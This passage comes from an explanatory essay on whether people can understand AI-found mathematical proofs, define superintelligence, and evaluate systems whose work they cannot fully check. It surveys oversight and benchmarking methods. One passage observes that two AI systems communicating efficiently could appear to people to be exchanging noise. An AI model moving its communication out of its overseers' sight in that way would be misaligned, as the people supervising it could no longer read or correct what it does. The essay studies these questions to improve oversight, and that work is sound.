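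The results are encouraging, but they come from a very small study with no control group. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned. More importantly, Schut and colleagues selected concepts that seemed teachable, so their study shows that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts, but it could not show how many of the others they can learn. Part of AlphaZero's strength also comes from calculating a huge number of variations, which no human player can learn to do.

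### The Riemann hypothesis after two weeks

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its expected pattern. *Bernhard Riemann* (2026) recounts that the mathematician André Weil once hoped to prove it, and later at least to read and understand a proof. In 1991, at 85, he said he would be content just to learn that a proof existed.

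In November 2026 mathematicians learned that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis existed before anyone could read one. Alpöge published about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, without an ordinary paper. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Reading the code would take a person about 16 years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first reactions, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's expectation that distilling the ideas would take years.

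Some commentators concluded that people could not understand the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, called it basically incomprehensible. Alpöge had said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. He added that most of the material was probably unnecessary.

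He was evidently right. By 22 November the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems, although it relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also lists a check, dated 25 November, of Sernau's shortened Lean proof. That version has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and would take under a month to read at the same speed. Before the end of the month, Liu (2026) had published *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, an account of about 700 pages that does not depend on the Lean code.

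Liu's introduction shows how someone can understand such a proof in outline. A violation of the hypothesis would force a certain weighted sum over primes to be large infinitely often, so it is enough to show that the sum, minus its expected value, stays small. Liu calls the corresponding quantity in the construction $\mathcal{R}$. The proof takes a large family of functions, estimates a kind of volume for it from above and from below, and obtains

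$$D(A - 3L) \leq n(A - m\mathcal{R} + L) + 2DI_0.$$

Here $n$ and $D$ are the sizes of two spaces of functions, with $n$ only slightly smaller than $D$. $A$ is a common scale, $m$ is the length of a chain of steps, and $L$ and $I_0$ are errors. A reader with school algebra can see why the inequality keeps $\mathcal{R}$ small: if $\mathcal{R}$ were too large, the right-hand side would be smaller than the left, which is impossible. Proving the inequality takes most of the 700 pages and draws on several advanced branches of number theory.

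Explanations of the proof have kept getting shorter and more public. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on it to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves one essential estimate unproved. Two weeks after the release, mathematicians could follow the overall strategy and work through a complete written version. It is too early to know whether anyone understands the whole argument well enough to explain why it had to work.

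De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the purpose of a proof is to provide this kind of understanding. Mathematicians should be able to share and grasp a proof, so that each can check it without relying on anyone's word. The original Lean archive fell short of that standard. But the written versions are derived from the archive, and if mathematicians come to grasp them, the archive will have led to the insight that De Toffoli and Duede want.

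The case is weaker evidence about cognitive closure than it first appears. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador notes that the argument does not seem to have required any new type of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search in chess. Zador says he is not a mathematician, but Liu's account partly supports him, since it relies on results from the existing literature. If Zador is right, the difficulty lay in the length of the argument and the number of fields it combined. Mathematicians overcame much of that difficulty in days with AI help, and did not have to acquire a concept that McGinn or Chomsky would expect the human mind to reject. A proof in Lean may never require such a concept, because every definition in it must reduce to basic notions that people chose.

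### A backlog without a barrier

Experts have also come to understand other AI proofs from the same autumn. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz studied it with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with the model GPT-6 Astra. According to Aaronson, within about a month she probably understood the proof as well as anyone and had given two whiteboard lectures on it. Aaronson also reported in November that human experts had gone through and understood the AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

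Leading experts dropped other work to study these famous results, but most results will not get that attention. Torres reports that OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. If each took one team of experts a month to digest, a single team would need about 31 years, while 377 teams could finish in a month. By then the models might have produced thousands more. People could be able to understand every one of these proofs and still never understand most of them.

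Authors can also fail to understand their own papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for 2027 because its committee thought AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. In November the conference listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

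Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck if AI can generate huge numbers of proofs. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result, comparable to the credit mathematicians have traditionally received for proving one. That could persuade more experts to spend a month on somebody else's theorem, but it would not help much if proofs also became longer and harder to compress. The Riemann proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, but its author had made no effort to keep it short, and nobody knows how far the next one will shrink.

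## Whether people can define an ability they cannot grasp

Even without settling whether human understanding has fixed limits, a sceptic can argue that nobody is able to define superintelligence:

1. To define superintelligence, people must say what it can do that humans cannot.
2. People cannot specify abilities that they cannot conceive.
3. Therefore people cannot define superintelligence.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the abilities might all be conceivable. A machine that only proved theorems and designed drugs much faster than people would have no ability that people could not describe. A careful sceptic would therefore restrict the argument to quality superintelligence and assume that at least some of the abilities that distinguish such a mind are inconceivable to humans. The sceptic would add that "greatly exceeds us" does not help define those abilities, because it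 leaves out what the mind exceeds us at, and nobody can say what that is.

Science fiction makes the second premise plausible. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Vernor Vinge recalls trying to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can invent a character stronger or richer than anyone alive, but cannot write down thoughts cleverer than any the author can have.

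### Describing what nobody has met

In 1801 the physicist Johann Ritter spread sunlight into a spectrum and put silver chloride, which darkens in light, at different points along it. It darkened fastest just beyond the violet end, where he could see no light. Ritter could define the invisible rays by where they fell and how they affected silver chloride, without having to imagine a colour beyond violet.

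In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell called this knowledge by description, as opposed to acquaintance, which is direct awareness of a thing. People know something by description when they know that exactly one thing has a certain property. Before an election, they know that the candidate with the most votes will win, but not which candidate that is. In the same way, people could understand "a mind that outperforms every human at virtually everything" without having met one or being able to follow its thoughts.

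Mathematics has a more extreme example. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which of its $n$ states it enters next. Some machines never halt. The busy beaver value $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps taken by any halting machine with $n$ states and two symbols, starting from a tape of zeros. $S(1) = 1$ because a one-state machine either halts on its first step or moves to another zero and repeats that step forever.

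The definition is exact, because there are finitely many machines with $n$ states and each one either halts or does not. But no program can calculate $S(n)$ for every $n$. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any given machine halts, by running the machine for $S(n)$ steps. A machine still running after that will never stop. Turing proved that no general method can decide whether machines halt, so no such program exists.

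The values of $S(2)$, $S(3)$ and $S(4)$ are 6, 21 and 107. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of $S(4)$, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that $S(5)$ is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a computer-checked proof of this, covering 181,385,789 machines. $S(6)$ is larger than a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. bbchallenge's *BB(6)* still listed its value as unsolved in November 2026, and Aaronson told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the number is "way beyond anything that we could ever grasp". If ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, is free of contradictions, nobody can use it to prove the value of $S(748)$.

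People can therefore define a number exactly even when they have no hope of calculating it. The definition of superintelligence is less exact, but mostly not because of the limits of human thought, since anyone could make the word "greatly" precise by choosing a numerical threshold.

A definition of superintelligence can even leave out abilities. *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (Chae, 2026) defines it by a system's internal activity. Roughly, a system qualifies if its overall level of activity recovers quickly from a disturbance while a sizeable share of the patterns within that activity fade very slowly, and if that share does not shrink as the system grows. Taken literally, this definition refutes the first premise, but it does not guarantee that such a system could outperform anyone at anything, so the sceptic can fairly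 reply that Chae has defined something else under the same name.

A more convincing definition would mention what the system achieves. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of a program that is building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of an entire star. Whether anyone calls the program "intelligent" hardly matters at that point. Astronomers would notice if a Dyson sphere blocked the Sun from view, even though nobody knows how to build one.

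### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has applied this kind of description to minds. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for both in any position. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still predict that Kasparov will win.

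Chess ratings turn such predictions into numbers. Under the standard formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points, counting a draw as half a point. "A player rated 400 points above the world champion" therefore describes an ability precisely enough to test, even though no human could say in advance how that player would play.

Yudkowsky calls this situation Vingean uncertainty. As a player gets stronger, a weaker observer becomes surer of the result and less sure of the moves. This uncertainty about moves is unavoidable, because anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that programmers who want a program to play superhuman chess have to give up predicting its moves unaided.

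A thought experiment on Arbital shows that expecting a player to win is different from expecting particular moves. You play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, assign a probability to every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than you realized and your chances get worse, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

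These predictions depend on knowing the player's goal. A passenger whose friend is driving through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport, because the friend is trying to get there. If people didn't know a superintelligence's goals, they couldn't predict the outcome it would bring about.

Yudkowsky thinks people could sometimes recognise intelligence even then. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could tell that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. They might reasonably infer that its designers were more intelligent than humans. But they could do this only because they already knew what electricity was and why someone might want to move it without waste.

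### Effects that people would not recognise

The sceptic can give up the first premise and still object that an effect defines an ability only for someone who can recognise the effect. Russell would have agreed in part, because he thought people could understand a description only if they were already acquainted with everything it was made of, including general ideas. Ritter, for example, could describe ultraviolet light by the darkening it caused because he knew what darkening was, even though he had never seen the light itself.

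Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They might think of diverting a cold stream through the house, but would not recognise the sketch as a solution. LessWrong's *strong uncontainability* explains that they would first have to learn how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. But they would feel the room getting cooler if the machine were switched on.

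LessWrong also raises the possibility that a superintelligence might have powers nobody could explain to humans even after they had seen them at work, just as nobody can explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee would still feel the cool air, though. A harder case is a chimpanzee that watches someone sign the deed to a house. It sees a hand leave marks on paper, but it has no concept of ownership, so it cannot tell that anything important has changed. If a superintelligence did things as far beyond people as property law is beyond a chimpanzee, people could not say what it had achieved, and might not notice that it had achieved anything.

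Whether the second premise is true therefore depends on what "conceive" means. If it means imagining how someone would do something, the premise is false, because people can specify abilities that no computer could have, such as stating $S(n)$ for every $n$. If it means having any concept of the result, the premise is true, but the argument then works only if superintelligence is defined by results of which people have no concept. Bostrom does not define it that way. His "domains of interest" are presumably those that interest humans, so a system qualifies by far exceeding people in areas like science and strategy, even if it also does things they would never notice.

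This defence helps less with quality superintelligence. Besides the comparison with other animals, *Superintelligence 5* mentions a comparison between humans who have certain cognitive capabilities and humans who lack them. In each case the person making the comparison has the ability that the other party lacks, and so can say what is missing. When people compare themselves with a better mind, they are the ones who lack the ability. They can reasonably suspect that they lack something, but they cannot learn from the comparison what it is.

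Quality superintelligence still means something definite when it has results that people can recognise, such as a drug that cures a disease for reasons no doctor can follow. Mastery of a subject people cannot conceive of might often produce such results, just as people who know no number theory can notice that someone has broken their codes. Without such results, people can define it only with a phrase like "whatever lies beyond us".

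The phrase "an ability people cannot grasp" probably describes many different abilities. A mouse cannot grasp calculus, property law or a bat's sonar, and these have very little in common. Zoologists define invertebrates by their lack of a backbone, so the group includes wasps, snails and jellyfish. The definition is clear, but you learn little else about an animal from knowing that it is an invertebrate. Similarly, two minds could surpass humans in two different domains that no human can conceive of, and neither would have to be more intelligent than the other.

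### Output that is both new and learnable

Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and their colleagues at Google DeepMind make the observer part of a definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. They call these products artifacts, and they could be anything from aircraft designs to strategies for a game. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts. The system's output is novel if, however much the observer has seen, any future artifact is followed by one that is harder to predict:

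$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T : \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over any randomness in the output. The output is learnable if seeing more of the earlier artifacts always makes a later one easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T : \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

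An error of $T - t$ would satisfy both conditions. After two artifacts, the observer's error is 8 for the tenth and 18 for the twentieth, so later artifacts are always more surprising. After five artifacts, those errors fall to 5 and 15, so the observer is learning.

Examples from Hughes and colleagues show why they need both conditions:

| Output | Observer | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
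| Static on a television | a person | only until its statistics are familiar | yes, at first |
| A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels | a person | yes | no |
| New aircraft designs | a mouse | yes | no |
| New aircraft designs | a student of aerospace engineering | yes | yes |
| New aircraft designs | an alien expert with vast knowledge | no | yes |

A system can therefore be open-ended for one observer and not for another. An expert can keep learning from a Go program that improves by playing against itself. An average player eventually finds its style too strange to learn from, and an observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it.

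People do not strictly meet the learnability condition even with human writing. Someone who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker condition that allows further experience to occasionally make predictions worse.

Requiring a superintelligence to be open-ended for human observers creates a more serious difficulty. A system could improve until people no longer learned anything from it. It would then no longer be open-ended for them, so its improvement would disqualify it as a superintelligence. Hughes and colleagues avoid this by allowing other observers, including the AI itself, which might have a better memory and keep learning from its own work after people could not. But their formal conditions leave the choice of observer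 open. They give priority to humans because they want AI to be useful and safe, which is a sensible aim for developers but does not determine how intelligent a system is.

Nor is open-endedness enough for superintelligence. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended although it can do nothing but play Go.

### Mistaking superhuman output for noise

Like the person watching the random channels, the mouse in the aircraft example cannot learn to predict what comes next. The aircraft designs are full of structure, but the mouse cannot find it. People could also miss the structure in what a superintelligence does, even if they had all the concepts needed to understand it.

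A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short string of random digits, called a seed, into a much longer one. For example, it might turn a 256-bit seed into a file of 8 billion bits, which anyone with the program and the seed can reproduce. If the generator is secure, an observer without the seed cannot predict the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin, unless they have enough computing power to try something like all $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) possible seeds. Cryptographers believe that secure generators exist but have not proved it.

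Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to argue that information depends on the observer. They divide the information in a dataset into epiplexity, which is the structure that an observer with a given amount of computing power can learn, and time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random to that observer. An observer who can search all the seeds can tell that a short program produced the 8-billion-bit file, but the file is pure noise to an observer who can't, even if both know exactly what a pseudorandom generator is.

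A limited observer can also find structure that a more powerful one would have no use for. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and small patterns called gliders move across it. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell, while one with less has to learn about gliders to make good predictions. A superintelligence's concepts might therefore not include all of ours, because it could do without some that people need.

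Efficient communication can look like noise as well. English is easy to recognise partly because it is redundant. For example, u nearly always follows q, so it adds almost no information. Removing every such regularity shortens a message but also makes it look random to anyone who does not know the code. Lachmann's *The Physical Limits of Communication* shows that the most efficient message sent by electromagnetic radiation would look just like the glow of a hot object to a receiver who did not know the format. Two machines communicating as efficiently as possible might therefore appear to be exchanging noise.

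People can just as easily mistake noise for intelligent output. Noise is incomprehensible too, so failing to understand a system's output is no evidence that the system is intelligent. Yudkowsky notes that an AI might surprise people by considering options they tend to overlook, and still be less competent than they are.

People can sometimes tell from an output's effects that it is more than noise, even if they can't read it. A bank customer can't read an encrypted payment instruction, but can see that the money has arrived. If a string of apparently random digits led a laboratory to produce a working vaccine, nobody would still call it noise. If the string never had any effect that people could recognise, they would have no grounds for thinking it came from a superintelligence.

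## Measuring systems whose work people cannot fully judge

People can understand what it would mean for a machine to outperform them at virtually everything without being able to tell whether a particular machine does. Researchers usually measure a system's abilities with benchmarks, and an ordinary benchmark needs people to write the questions, supply the correct answers and grade the results. A computer may do the grading, but only by applying an answer key or a rule that someone wrote. People already make mistakes in this work. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* lists wrong answer keys among the reasons benchmark scores mislead, and notes that a "superhuman" score often means only that a model beat the average human accuracy.

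Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, argue that ordinary benchmarks will stop working as models improve. They define a "post-comprehension regime", in which at least one of four conditions holds:

- people cannot reliably write questions that challenge the best models;
- people have no trustworthy answers, because they cannot in practice verify even an answer that a model proposes;
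- people cannot evaluate a whole answer;
- people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one, so labels of difficulty stop meaning anything.

Mathematics tests went from primary-school arithmetic to research-level problems in about five years, and research mathematicians reportedly needed months to write a few hundred research-level problems. If no model can solve a problem, it may be very hard or it may contain a mistake, and finding out which can require nearly solving it.

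Having one AI system grade another does not remove the need for correct answers to check against. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves this for calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that claims to be certain of every answer has a calibration error of 0 if it is always right and 1 if it is always wrong. The questions, answers and stated confidence could be identical in both cases, so a grader who sees nothing else must give the same estimate for both. The safest estimate is 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 either way. *The Verification Tax* applies this result to AI judges however capable they are, which seems too strong, because a judge that can work out the answers has the missing information. But people would then need a way to know that the judge was right.

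Some evaluation methods rely on an assumption instead of an answer key. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) ranks models by how well one model's answers help to predict another's. This assumes that good models tend to agree because each has found the truth, but models that shared a mistake would also predict one another well.

### Contests

Two programs can play chess without anyone knowing the best moves, because the rules determine who won. Researchers turn such results into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that player $a$ beats player $b$ depends only on the difference between their ratings:

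$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

Elo ratings in chess use the same curve with different units, and each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction, so a rating is informative only when compared with other players' ratings.

Game results can't be used to measure how far a program is ahead of people once people lose every game. A person who loses 100 games out of 100 might be 700 rating points below the program or 7,000, since both gaps fit the results. More losses would raise the smallest plausible gap but would never set an upper limit.

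A chain of weaker programs can help rate a program that is too strong for people to test directly. Suppose one program is rated 400 points above the best human, a second 400 above the first, and a third 400 above the second. The third is then 1,200 points above the human, who should score about 0.1% against it. This prediction assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to others, which is not always true. For example, an amateur learned to beat the Go program KataGo with a trick. Even a reliable chain measures only how well the players play one game.

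### What a proof checker certifies

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can do most of the grading, because it checks every step of a derivation, whoever wrote it. Marro and colleagues object that if an AI-written formal proof is too long to inspect, people have to trust the system they are evaluating. This objection is weak, because the checker is a separate program and much simpler than the AI that wrote the proof.

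Their other two objections are better. Many important tasks have no formal version, and a formal statement can differ from what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0, and the harmless-looking claim that every natural number $n$ is greater than $n - 1$ fails when $n$ is 0. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions.

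Such errors occur in serious work. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, mention a manuscript released by OpenAI whose theorem concerns two-dimensional objects. The Lean version omits that restriction, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. They collected 197 formal statements from 18 projects and judged that 110 did not match the mathematics they were meant to express. Because they had searched the projects' histories for suspected discrepancies, this is not a typical error rate. The best of six models they tested classified 82.7% of the statements correctly, but the reference answers came partly from another model, GPT-6 Astra. It made the initial judgements, and a person reviewed only the cases where it was unsure.

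Checking a statement still takes much less work than checking a proof. The main theorem of one project on Brownian motion depends on 227 definitions and results, of which a tool selects 14 for people to read. People can also check a statement before anyone has proved it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind project, is a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. When AI-assisted work produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, formal proofs could use a statement already in the collection, so nobody could suspect that someone had adjusted it to fit the proof.

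The project's contributors had by then corrected 291 faulty statements. In at least 83% of them, the original wording was accurate and explicit but the Lean translation was not. Sometimes the original was at fault. For example, attempts to formalise a problem posed by Paul Erdős, number 978 in a standard list, showed that the question as written needed several extra conditions. AI provers help to find such errors, because an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often means that the problem is misstated.

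A collection of open conjectures can test for superhuman ability. People have to write the questions, but they don't have to supply or grade the answers. A system that proved a thousand of the conjectures would have done something no mathematician has. It would be less clear by how much the system surpassed them, because nobody knows how many of the conjectures mathematicians would have settled if they had all spent a year on the collection.

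### Answers that survive criticism

Marro and colleagues propose a test for work that nobody can check in full. They count an answer as correct if no critic produces convincing evidence that it is wrong. The evidence must be a witness, such as a counterexample, a failed test case or a contradiction between two lines, which a judge can check by looking at a small part of the answer. For example, a judge who cannot verify a 50-page proof may still easily see that line 12 divides by zero.

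Their procedure has four steps:

1. One model writes a question along with its own answer, and all the other models look for faults in both. A single confirmed fault eliminates the question.
2. A second model answers the question. If it gives up, it loses.
3. The author of the question either accepts the answer or presents a witness against it. It may also object that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check.
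4. The two models can debate the objection for up to five turns each, and then the models not involved vote on it. If they disagree, a person decides, looking only at the disputed point.

The results produce two ratings for each model. If $\beta_b$ is the strength of model $b$ at answering, $\alpha_a$ the strength of model $a$ at writing hard questions and finding errors, and $\delta_{a,i}$ the extra difficulty of its $i$-th question, the probability that the answer survives is

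$$\sigma(\beta_b - \alpha_a - \delta_{a,i}), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

With $\beta_b = 2$, $\alpha_a = 1$ and $\delta_{a,i} = 0.5$, the probability is $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 62%. The model combines authorship and criticism in one number because the results cannot separate them. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error.

Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas, which gave 352 questions. The seven other models attempted each one, for 2,464 pairs of question and answerer. Removing faulty questions left 1,897 pairs, of which the answerer won 1,226 and the question's author 671. The four strongest models got all 44 of their questions through the first step, while GPT-3.5 got only eight through.

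The ratings appear to measure ability. They predicted 92% of results on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 65% for predicting the more common result. They also ranked the models in much the same order as three human-written mathematics competitions, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. People spent about 90 hours on the labelling.

An answer that survives can still be wrong. To estimate how often this happened, Marro and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, compare surviving answers to the same question. Of 3,779 pairs, 160 contradicted each other, so each of those 160 contained at least one wrong answer. Among the four strongest models, the share of contradictory pairs was at most 0.4%. This is reassuring, but two models trained on similar material can make the same mistake, and comparing their answers would not reveal it.

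The judges may one day be much weaker than the models they judge. To simulate this, the researchers replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn, and the rankings hardly changed even when GPT-3.5 was the judge. But the human judges had settled only 44 of the disputes over answers, so replacing them probably could not have changed the rankings much. It is more encouraging that GPT-3.5, which answered only 16% of questions correctly, agreed with GPT-5.4's verdicts on criticisms 95% of the time. Finding an error seems easier than avoiding one, at least in the kind of mathematics these models wrote questions about.

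The ratings have no natural zero, for the same reason as in chess. People could take part as answerers, but if none of their answers survived, the ratings would only place people somewhere below the models.

### Experts who can only rule things out

A heart specialist may rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgements, even if no expert knows the correct answer to any question.

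Suppose each question has $K$ options and an expert has ruled one of them out. If the system's accuracy is $A$, it answers wrongly in a share $1 - A$ of cases. When it is wrong, it has picked one of $K - 1$ wrong options, and if the expert's choice among those is random, the two coincide once in $K - 1$ times. The system therefore picks the ruled-out option with frequency

$$q = \frac{1 - A}{K - 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = 1 - (K - 1)q.$$

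With four options, a system that picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time has an accuracy of $1 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0.7$.

The calculation works only if the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Experts who could choose which option to rule out would probably pick the silliest. A system that never chose the silliest option would then have a $q$ of 0 and an estimated accuracy of 100%, even if it was wrong half the time. Yin and colleagues avoid this by assigning a specialist to each option and picking one of the specialists at random for each question. The heart specialist, for example, is asked only whether the answer is heart disease. A "yes" gives the correct answer, and a "no" rules out a wrong option at random.

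Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one, so the method needs more judgements. To be as precise as $n$ ordinary answers, it needs

$$\left(1 + \frac{K - 2}{A}\right) n$$

of them. With four options and an accuracy of 0.7, that means 386 judgements in place of 100 answers.

The method suits problems that are too broad for any one expert but can be divided into parts that some expert knows well. It would not help with a problem beyond every specialist. It also needs a list of options that includes the right one, but a system far more capable than people might often be most valuable when it proposes something nobody had thought to list.

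### Scales with people on them, and one without

None of these methods measures how far a system is ahead of people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, address this by defining difficulty in terms of the whole human population. If a share $p$ of humanity would succeed at a task, its level is

$$L = -\log_B p.$$

With a base $B$ of 10, one person in 10 succeeds at a level 1 task and one in 1,000 at a level 3 task. There are 18 scales, for abilities such as attention and comprehension, so a system gets a level on each scale and nobody has to average the levels.

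No one has tested a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues gave language models results from school assessments and reasoning tests, described the people who had taken them, and had the models estimate how everyone else would do. To check the method, they had the models predict a full group's results from those of a subgroup. The estimates were off by an average of 3 or 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 on an international test of school mathematics and science. Predicting how the rest of the world would do is presumably harder.

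Human data can place tasks on this scale only up to about level 9.9, where just one of the roughly 8 billion people alive would succeed ($\log_{10}(8 \times 10^9) \approx 9.9$). A task at level 12 would be one that only one person in a trillion could do, and there have never been a trillion people. Any task that nobody can do lies above 9.9, but human data can't show how far above, whether the task is slightly too hard for the best human or far too hard.

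The limit also depends on the base. Romero and colleagues had begun with guidelines that sort tasks into levels from 0 to "5 and above", and expected success to become ten times rarer with each level. In fact the rate differed between abilities:

| Ability | Estimated base | Level at which one person in 8 billion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (roughly, the length of a task) | 32 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 8.0 |
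| All abilities, as first assumed | 10 | 9.9 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 14.0 |

For comprehension, the base was close to 1, so tasks at higher levels were barely harder for people, and the levels need redefining. In practice, the human data run out at much lower levels than the table suggests. Even at level 5 with a base of 10, only 80,000 people worldwide would succeed, and few of them are likely to have taken the tests.

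José Hernández-Orallo, one of Romero's co-authors, has also built a scale that does not use human results, described in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026). The scale relies on the fact that a puzzle can be much easier to write than to solve. An AI system invents a rule, such as "the first letter of each chemical element", and generates the sequence H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O. The system under test sees only the sequence and has to continue it. The rule gives the answer, so the system that wrote it does not need to solve the puzzle.

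A sequence is a fair question only if one continuation is clearly simplest. The letters a, b, b, c, c might continue with another c, if each letter's position in the alphabet sets how many times it appears, or with a d, if every letter after the first appears twice. Hernández-Orallo rejects such cases or shows more of the sequence. He then measures difficulty in bits, using the hint with the lowest total that lets a small reference model find the continuation. A hint to which the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts for 10 bits, and taking 1,024 steps to use it adds another 10. Each extra bit doubles the search required.

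Of the first 151 puzzles, 51 passed every check. Twelve language models did worse on puzzles with more bits (a correlation of −0.79). According to a curve fitted to the results, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would solve most puzzles of up to about 130 bits but fewer than a third of those above 190. The hardest puzzles had about 380 bits. A small model had therefore certified puzzles that were too hard for a far more capable one, as people would have to do to test a superintelligence.

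The numbers depend heavily on the reference model, much as the Legg-Hutter score depends on the reference machine. With a different small model as the reference, the hardest certified puzzle had only 187 bits, and the range in which GPT-5.6 Sol mostly failed shrank to between 178 and 187 bits. The test also covers only sequences, and someone could be very good at those without being able to run a hospital. The bits also don't measure how far a system is ahead of people. People could take the test too, but presumably none of them could solve the hardest puzzles.

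### Unsolved questions and solved ones

Researchers can test models on questions that people have failed to answer, rather than inventing hard ones. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with 3 million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and selected 500 that seemed clear, difficult and objective. They range from mathematics problems to requests to identify a science fiction story from half-remembered details. Since there was no answer key, AI "validators" checked the models' answers for errors and passed the promising answers to people.

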